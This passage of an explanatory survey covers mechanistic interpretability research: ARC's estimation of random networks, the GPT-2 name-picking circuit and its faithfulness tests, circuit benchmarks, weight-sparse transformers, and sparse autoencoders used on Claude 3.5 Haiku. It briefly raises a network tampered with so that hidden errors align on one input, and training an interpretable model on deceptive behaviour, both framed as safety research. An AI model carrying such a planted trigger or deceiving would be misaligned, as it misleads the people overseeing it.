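A heuristic explanation relies on a default assumption that may be false. If someone had tampered with a network so that thousands of tiny errors lined up on one particular input, an estimate that treats the errors as unrelated would miss the problem, but a valid proof would not.

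### ARC's results on random networks

In 2025 ARC set itself a more concrete goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly as large as the network or smaller, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same amount of computation. The algorithm must work from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

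The motivation for this work is to estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities with about 3 million samples and multiply them to get 10^−18, whereas someone who only watches for catastrophes would need about 10^18 samples.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for one type of network, a stack of feed-forward layers with random weights and random inputs. Their method tracks summary statistics, called cumulants, of each layer's activations. The simplest are the averages and the covariances, which measure how pairs of activations vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.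 The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes these statistics until it reaches the average output, without running any inputs through the network.

For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with the same compute. With four hidden layers, they had between a tenth and a hundredth. With eight, the versions that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling. The method also worked well for rare events. Using as much compute as about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent, although most sets of 5,700 samples would contain no such event.

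Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error shrinks as the layers get wider, whereas the bound in the worst-case example above would get looser. But random networks are the most favourable case for this approach, because their weights are unrelated. A trained network contains structure that someone has to find first. They say that their method would not work throughout training, and that extending it to trained networks is a key challenge.

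ARC also ran a public contest to improve on its methods. jamesrahenry, a participant, describes the contest's networks as having 32 layers of 256 neurons with random weights. One entry, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), had an adjusted error 4.2 times lower than the sampling reference. It used the same carefully chosen inputs for every network, so its success is better evidence for clever sampling than for explanation.

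### Larger networks

Nobody has used either approach to guarantee or estimate the overall behaviour of a large language model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main bottleneck for compact proofs is that people must write each one by hand. Researchers have written such proofs for networks that perform modular addition and related operations, and got useful bounds. The paper suggests deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a second trained model that rewrites a network's activations in terms of a few active features. Even if this automated the writing, structureless error would remain a problem in networks with many layers.

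Another option is to prove a weaker guarantee, one that covers only small changes to a single chosen input rather than every possible input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds for such changes and can certify, for example, that the same few positions will continue to receive the most attention.

In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers admits that ARC has yet to fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure in trained weights and using it. ARC plans to watch a network during training and record structure as it forms, because the finished weights could hide it. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does, and the same could in principle be true of a network.

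ARC also no longer aims for explanations written for people. It expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and wants an algorithm to process it instead. Such an explanation might be faithful enough for the algorithm to detect the risk of a rare catastrophe, but it would not be understandable in the sense used here. The compact proofs use short explanations that people can read, but their guarantees get weaker as the proofs get shorter.

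## How GPT-2 picks a name: 26 attention heads and a three-step story

Researchers trained most of the networks discussed so far on a single task to study them, but GPT-2 small learned to predict ordinary text. It has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how, and was the first account to follow a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output in such detail.

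They wrote 15 sentence templates of this kind and filled them with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of the resulting prompts, GPT-2 preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, its attention heads carry out three steps:

1. Find all the earlier names (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

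### The heads behind the story

To find the heads, the researchers worked backwards from the model's output. They measured the gap between GPT-2's scores for the two names just before the softmax, which is 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". They then ran GPT-2 on a version of the prompt with three unrelated names, recorded one head's output, and inserted it into the original run only along the direct route from that head to the model's output. If the gap shrank, the head contributed directly to the answer. Next they looked for heads that influenced those heads, and so on back towards the start of the sentence.

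This search gave 26 of the 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Also detect the repetition, by looking at the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers away from "John" |
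| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names, but matter mainly when the name movers are missing |

The last two classes, with ten of the 26 heads, are not part of the three-step story. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads stop GPT-2 from being too confident when it is wrong. Following later work by McDougall and colleagues, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes one of these two heads as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text.

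The researchers were surprised to find backup heads. When they ablated all three name movers, these heads took over, and the gap fell by only 5 percent. The researchers kept the eight backup heads with the largest effects. Four of these behave like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mostly to "John".

Backups also make it hard to judge which heads matter. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that overwriting the backup heads reduced the gap by 0.74, while overwriting the name movers reduced it by only 0.14. When they held samples of the later heads at their normal values, so that those heads could not compensate, the reductions were 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers. Ordinary ablation alone would have made the backups look like the main mechanism.

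The second step of the story is also a simplification. The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name to avoid and where in the sentence it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by inserting the heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that the gap was roughly

2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. With the right name but the wrong position, the measured gap was −0.99, so GPT-2 picked "John". "Avoid the place where the repeated name first stood" would be closer to what these heads do than "remove the repeated name", although it is harder to remember.

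Even the 26-head version leaves most of GPT-2 unexplained. The researchers left the feed-forward parts running, and these hold about two thirds of the weights in GPT-2's layers. Ablating all of them after the first layer makes GPT-2 unable to do the task, but the circuit doesn't explain what they contribute. On average, GPT-2 gives the right name a probability of 49 percent. The circuit explains only why that name gets a higher probability than the other one, not why GPT-2 predicts a name at all.

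### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. In these tests, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, K is a set of heads to remove, and C \ K is the circuit without those heads. F(C) is the average gap when only the circuit's heads work normally. To compute it, they replaced every other head's output with its average over prompts that use three different names.

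- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The circuit's average gap was 3.10, which is 87 percent of the whole model's 3.56. People usually quote this percentage for the circuit, but it does not mean that the circuit gets 87 percent of prompts right or accounts for 87 percent of the computation. A gap of 3.10 means odds of about 22 to 1 in favour of the right name, and 3.56 means about 35 to 1.

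The completeness test is meant to catch missing backups. In the earlier network, which copies its input to both A and B, the circuit {A} would fail this test because removing A breaks the circuit but not the network. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of the sets.

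Minimality is easier to satisfy because the researchers can choose a different K for each head. Every head changed the gap by at least 1 percent of its original size.

They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative heads and a few others. Its average gap was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have had a good reason to drop half of the heads. But the smaller circuit did worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them.

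### The score depends on the ablation

The 87 percent figure also depends on how the researchers switched off the rest of GPT-2. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Cutting individual connections between parts, instead of overwriting whole heads, raised the scores a lot. Using activations from a single other prompt, instead of an average over many, tended to lower them. Switching parts off at every position in the text also tended to lower them, because the original test had left each head working only at the positions where the circuit needed it.

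Cutting connections at particular positions seems the fairest test, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in those terms. But the median score on that test was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 did.

Part of the difficulty is that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program rather than training. It outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activations with those from another input doesn't change the output, so by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. But replacing them with zeros breaks the network, which implies that the connection does belong.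 Either answer is reasonable, depending on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

Setting the heads outside the circuit to zero would test whether the circuit explains why GPT-2 outputs a name at all. Setting them to their average outputs keeps the information that a name comes next, so it tests only whether the circuit explains the choice between names. A report of a faithfulness score should therefore describe both the ablation and the set of inputs.

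### Prompts that repeat both names

If GPT-2 removes every repeated name, as in the three-step story, it should fail when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead of Mary, the figure was 0.4 percent. This is evidence that people can use the story to predict the model's behaviour, although the researchers admit that someone could have found these prompts without it. But GPT-2 still chose correctly more than three quarters of the time when both names were repeated, even though, according to the story, it should have had no name left to output.

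Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on such prompts too.

| Prompt | Average gap, GPT-2 | Average gap, circuit | Circuit ÷ GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, and better than the three-step story predicts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which cuts off every route outside the circuit. In the original prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes only the routes by which the second "John" reaches the duplicate-token heads. In the new prompts "Mary" is repeated too, but the circuit receives no information about the second "Mary", so it always suppresses "John".

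Restoring ten connections for the second "Mary", and another ten for the third, brought the ratios to 0.77 and 0.78. The new circuits used exactly the same 26 heads as the original. GPT-2 apparently detects both repeated names and then favours one of them. An early head that attends mostly to whichever name came first seems to help decide which one. The description of the heads therefore fit the changed prompt better than the three-step story did.

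Rewording a prompt can change the circuit the model uses, even when the three-step story still applies. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into groups according to the prompt's format. An explanation based on 15 templates may therefore average over several mechanisms.

### Errors that cancel

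Faithfulness scores can also hide disagreements on individual prompts. Suppose that a model and a circuit produce these gaps on four prompts, where a negative number means that the wrong name wins:

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 175% |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −33% |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | −300% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | −27% |

The circuit's average gap equals the model's, so it scores 100 percent by the usual method. Yet it doesn't match the model's gap on any single prompt, and on two of the four it picks a different name from the model. Averaging the per-prompt percentages instead gives −27 percent. Neither number describes the circuit well, and the second is unstable because a prompt where the model's gap is near zero can produce an enormous percentage.

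Miller and colleagues found both problems in the real circuit. Averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score than dividing the averages. The scores of individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average "but not for many single data points".

A circuit can still pick the right name when its gap is the wrong size, so Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the names that the circuit and GPT-2 chose. In their version of the test, the 26-head circuit had an average score of 0.956. It agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5 percent of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those GPT-2 got wrong. On the rest of GPT-2's mistakes, the circuit gave the correct name. GPT-2 gets fewer than 1 percent of these prompts wrong, so the two still agree on almost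 99 percent overall.

The researchers then restored some of the omitted heads at particular positions. With 63 of these additions, the circuit reproduced 75 percent of GPT-2's errors on new prompts, up from 14 percent, while agreement on the correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. One cause of the errors was the object that changes hands. When the researchers replaced the information about the object, such as a bone, with information about a snack, the right name returned in 107 of the 137 mistakes that the additions had brought back.

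The three-step story gives no reason to think it matters whether John gives Mary a bone or a snack. It explains how GPT-2 usually succeeds but explains little about why the model sometimes fails, which is the weakness Hendrycks and Hiscott expect of short explanations. The larger circuit does better on the failures, but it has more than three times as many parts.

### Circuit-finding on benchmarks

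Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Researchers have since automated much of the search, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare the methods. It covers the name task, arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. A method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark tests circuits of many sizes. For the circuit C_k, which contains a proportion k of the connections, faithfulness is

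f(C_k) = (m(C_k) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average gap between the right answer's score and that of a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The benchmark then summarises all the sizes in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Circuits score higher on CPR the better they do the task. CMD measures how far they are from the model in either direction, so 0 is perfect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the benchmark from a public competition and from earlier methods.

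| Task and model | CMD, random circuits | CMD, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Object colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 |

By this measure, the name task is close to solved, but harder tasks are not. However, CMD gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people might understand. A method would still score about 0.02 if its circuits recovered nothing until they had 2 percent of the connections and were perfect from then on.

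A more serious flaw in CPR is that circuits that exaggerate the model's preference can score above 1, which is the score for matching the model exactly at every size. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took first place on the leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. They acknowledge that very high values at some sizes can make up for low values at others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that their own circuits had better CMD scores than the ones published for that method. CMD is more relevant to explanation, since a circuit that is much better than the model at the task isn't faithful to the model.

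High scores also don't ensure that different methods find the same circuit. On the name task in a Llama model, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compared circuits from two variants of one method and found that only about 7 percent of the connections in either circuit appeared in both. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts. Some researchers have responded by applying several tests at once. Others have built circuits from different parts, such as single neurons, or trained models with few connections.

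All these scores measure how well a method locates the important parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that explaining what the parts do still largely requires human analysis, and proposes the first benchmark for AI agents that attempt it. Wang and colleagues could say which heads detect the second "John" and which copy "Mary", but a list of several hundred connections can have an excellent CMD score even if no one can explain what the connections do.

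## Language models trained with few connections so that their circuits are small

Wang and colleagues needed 26 attention heads to explain how an ordinary language model picks a name. An alternative is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. This resembles Rudin's call for models that need no separate explanation, but the result is still a neural network that someone has to interpret.

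In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In a normal, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every number in the residual stream. The model can then spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron has only a few connections, which a researcher can follow one at a time.

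### Keeping most weights at zero

The researchers trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, the training program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of weights it kept started at 100% and fell gradually, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. It also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

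One part of the model stayed dense, a table that adds a fixed score to each possible next token based only on the current token. The table is easy to understand, and it means the model doesn't have to use its few connections for common pairs of tokens.

To measure how small the circuits were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In their circuits, each edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A node can be a single neuron, one of the numbers an attention head works with, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream, so it is much smaller than an attention head.

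They then pruned the model for each task with a second round of training, which left the weights unchanged and learned which nodes to keep, with a penalty for each node kept. The other nodes were fixed at their average activation over the training data. They sought the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. Circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task.

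### Closing a quotation

Python accepts both "hello" and 'hello', but a string must end with the same quotation mark it began with. After `print("hello` the model should predict `")`, and after `print('hello` it should predict `')`. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows, where a "channel" is one of the numbers in the residual stream.

1. The embedding marks the opening token on two channels, one for single quotes and one for double quotes.
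2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward part read these channels. One neuron sets channel 985, which is positive for either kind of quote. The other sets channel 460, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 decides where to look. A head scores an earlier position by multiplying a number from the current position, the query, by a number from the earlier one, the key. Here the key comes from channel 985 and the query is always about the same positive number, so the opening quote gets the highest score.
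4. The head copies a third number, the value, from the position it attends to. The value comes from channel 460, so it carries the type of quote.
5. The head writes this number to a fifth channel at the current position. A positive number favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

If the opening quote scores 8 and nine other tokens score 0, the softmax gives the quote e^8 / (e^8 + 9) of the attention, or 99.7 percent. The words inside the string then hardly matter.

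This explanation is short and, unlike Wang and colleagues' account, goes down to individual weights. But it explains only one task. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes mean the same thing throughout the training data, but others do not.

Treating the query as constant is also a simplification. Fixing it at one value raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. Both increases are tiny, but their ratio suggests that roughly a sixth of what the query contributes depends on the text.

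### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

Using an explanation to predict something new is a better test of understanding. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An early head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

Averaging counts open brackets unreliably because the result also depends on the number of tokens. One open bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a flat list from a nested one. But two open brackets among 100 tokens give only 0.02. From this explanation, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also used the explanation to make the model close a flat list with two brackets, by putting extra open brackets in a comment before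 the list. The long lists caused errors in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit. They also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests (but doesn't prove) that the dense models count in the same way.

The bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for quotations. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The researchers left out other parts, which have another 1,217 connections, because they judged that the circuit could work without them. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, picking ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

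### Circuits that the pruning creates

A small circuit that performs a task may not show how the full model performs it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. They did on two of three tasks, and some did on the third.

Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to get more than 95 percent of the answers right. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10. No one had trained the model to do the nonsense task, but it had so many nodes that pruning could find a set whose removal happened to produce the right answers.

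Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name to predict the pronoun of the opposite gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, although the complete model was right 81 percent of the time.

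Drori mostly set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, even the choice between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method rather than the sparse training, which seems right. A commenter on the post suggests ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

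Besides measuring the loss of the OpenAI circuits, Gao and colleagues tested them by changing activations by hand and predicting the bracket mistakes. But they concede that the circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a test that replaces each activation with its value on other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is faithful, performance should not change.

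### The cost

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, since each neuron then has fewer connections. Training on more text made the models better but generally made their circuits larger.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think that better software would narrow the gap but that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

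They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. CWM has about a thousand times that many weights.

### Bridges to dense models

If people keep using dense models, a sparse model would be more useful as an explanation of a dense one. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model with the same number of layers. They added a bridge before each attention and feed-forward part. Each bridge is a pair of simple trained maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

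Training minimised the sum of four terms:

ordinary loss + translation error + mismatch (dense → sparse) + mismatch (sparse → dense)

The translation error measures how well each bridge predicts one model's activations from the other's. The mismatch terms measure how much the final probabilities differ from the dense model's when the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. A four-layer model has eight such parts, and taking each part from either model gives 2^8 = 256 possible combinations. Training covered only the combinations that switch models once.

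The researchers then changed a single channel in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge to the dense model. When they altered the channel for quote type, as if a double-quoted string had begun with a single quote, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. When they altered a channel that distinguishes lines ending in a colon, such as "while True:", from other lines, the dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less strongly.

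These results show that the dense model uses information about quotes and that the bridge can find it, but not that the dense model computes this information by the same steps as the sparse one. To count as an explanation of the dense model, the sparse model would have to pass the swap tests that define causal abstraction at every node of a circuit, not just at one the researchers picked. It should also reproduce the dense model's mistakes, whereas the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 mostly failed to reproduce GPT-2's. The same procedure should fail on a dense model with random weights. The bridges are nearly linear, so they are less likely to perform the computation themselves, as the complicated maps did for untrained Pythia models, but this remains possible.

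Other researchers make dense models sparser without training a new one from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix of weights W by a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few numbers and writes to a few others. This method gave circuits with fewer connections than other ways of replacing a single matrix, and needed less than 1 percent as much data. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small, after some further training to stop the errors from adding up. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix. They scored most circuits against the modified model, so those scores leave out any further error from differences between the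 modified model and the original.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead starts with a trained model and removes most of its attention connections through further training, without raising its loss. The resulting circuits are simpler, but the paper warns against treating them as complete explanations.

### Describing single weights

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether one short description could cover everything a weight does. They removed a weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python test for when the weight matters. One test checked whether the current token is "import" or "from".

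They scored a test f by removing the weight everywhere except where f holds:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A description passed if restoring the weight only on the tokens where the description applied recovered at least 75 percent of the weight's effect, and restoring it only on the other tokens recovered at most 25 percent. The description also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise the description "always" would pass with perfect recovery.

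| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Most of the apparent successes in the dense models were coincidences in the text, and the gap between sparse and dense models widened on new text. But even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some may have a role that these tests can't express, because almost all the tests check only a token and its neighbours. The rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the tests, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

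A description that passes shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. For a neuron that responds to numbers, the descriptions of its nine input weights included separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These descriptions are more detailed than "detects digits", but a reader still has to work out how the neuron uses the distinction.

### Few active neurons instead of few weights

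In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restricted the activations much more severely and left the weights dense. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer, but only the 8 most active ones at each position contribute to the output. Because so few can be active at once, each neuron tends to specialise.

To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron based on the text that activates it most, and then use only the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on 20 other examples. Random guessing would get about half of them right.

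| Model | Average score over 100 neurons |
|---|---|
| 8 active neurons per layer | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal width | 0.667 |
| Dense, equal loss | 0.605 |

The comparison at equal width shows that the improvement comes mostly from limiting the number of active neurons rather than from having more neurons overall. Within the range tested, a layer with 8 active neurons had to be only about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to keep the same loss.

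The circuits were small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent. Eleven neurons were enough to recover 95 percent of that probability, and removing them reduced it to about a fifth of its original value. On 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prompt, and the attention heads still run normally, so these circuits explain less of the computation than the quotation circuit does.

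The model is most useful for checking other methods, because researchers know which neurons it uses. Korznikov and colleagues compared two methods for finding features in dense models. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's output from a few features, and a transcoder learns to imitate the whole layer. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction, the transcoder's features matched the neurons' output directions with an average score of 0.71, and the autoencoder's features scored 0.47. Even the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately, although the model is small and has an unusually tidy structure.

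### Should researchers aim for complete understanding?

Some laboratories have turned away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI paper, defends that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows a programmer at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from present ones, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

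Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness, but weaker tests can guide the work until some method scores higher. As an example of progress, Gao contrasts the 26 heads in GPT-2, each with 64 channels, with OpenAI's circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because OpenAI trained the newer models, but not GPT-2, to have small circuits. Gao acknowledges the difference but thinks the method could extend to existing models.

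It may be impossible to train models of a useful size this way, an objection Gao largely accepts. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the cost of training "terrible" and describes training from scratch as a drawback to put up with for the sake of clean circuits. According to the forum post announcing the paper, the method will probably never produce frontier models directly. Gao and colleagues hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and to look for the same patterns in larger models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything.

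This plan depends on large models reusing the patterns found in small ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in a comment on the announcement how the method would scale to something such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of even the small sparse models remain unexplained.

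A reply to Gao's essay argues that reducing the compute needed for training would not be enough, because a capable model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. According to the reply, answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Backup parts and negative heads, like those in GPT-2, also make even approximate answers hard to trust. The reply's argument is a strong objection to the idea that one person could fully understand a large model. It is weaker against the quotation circuit, because a person can read the circuit's nine connections while a computer checks the rest of the model, provided that the check is stricter than the pruning was.

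## Diagrams of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gao and colleagues got small circuits by training unusual models. Anthropic's interpretability team instead studied an unmodified commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight model. The team trained a second network to stand in for part of it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the findings. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led the model to one particular token.

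The researchers simplified the computation in several stages to make it readable, and each stage lost part of it. They could measure the loss at most stages, but not at the last one.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons in dense models seem to mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model uses more concepts than it has neurons. If that is right, even a small diagram of neurons would be hard to read.

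A sparse autoencoder is a trained model that tries to recover the concepts. It takes a list of activations x, computes a much longer list of feature activations, and rebuilds x from those:

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σ aᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the pattern that activates feature i, bᵢ is a constant, and dᵢ is the pattern the feature adds to the rebuilt list. Training minimises the difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on active features, so only a few features are active on each token. Researchers then name a feature, for example "Texas", after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

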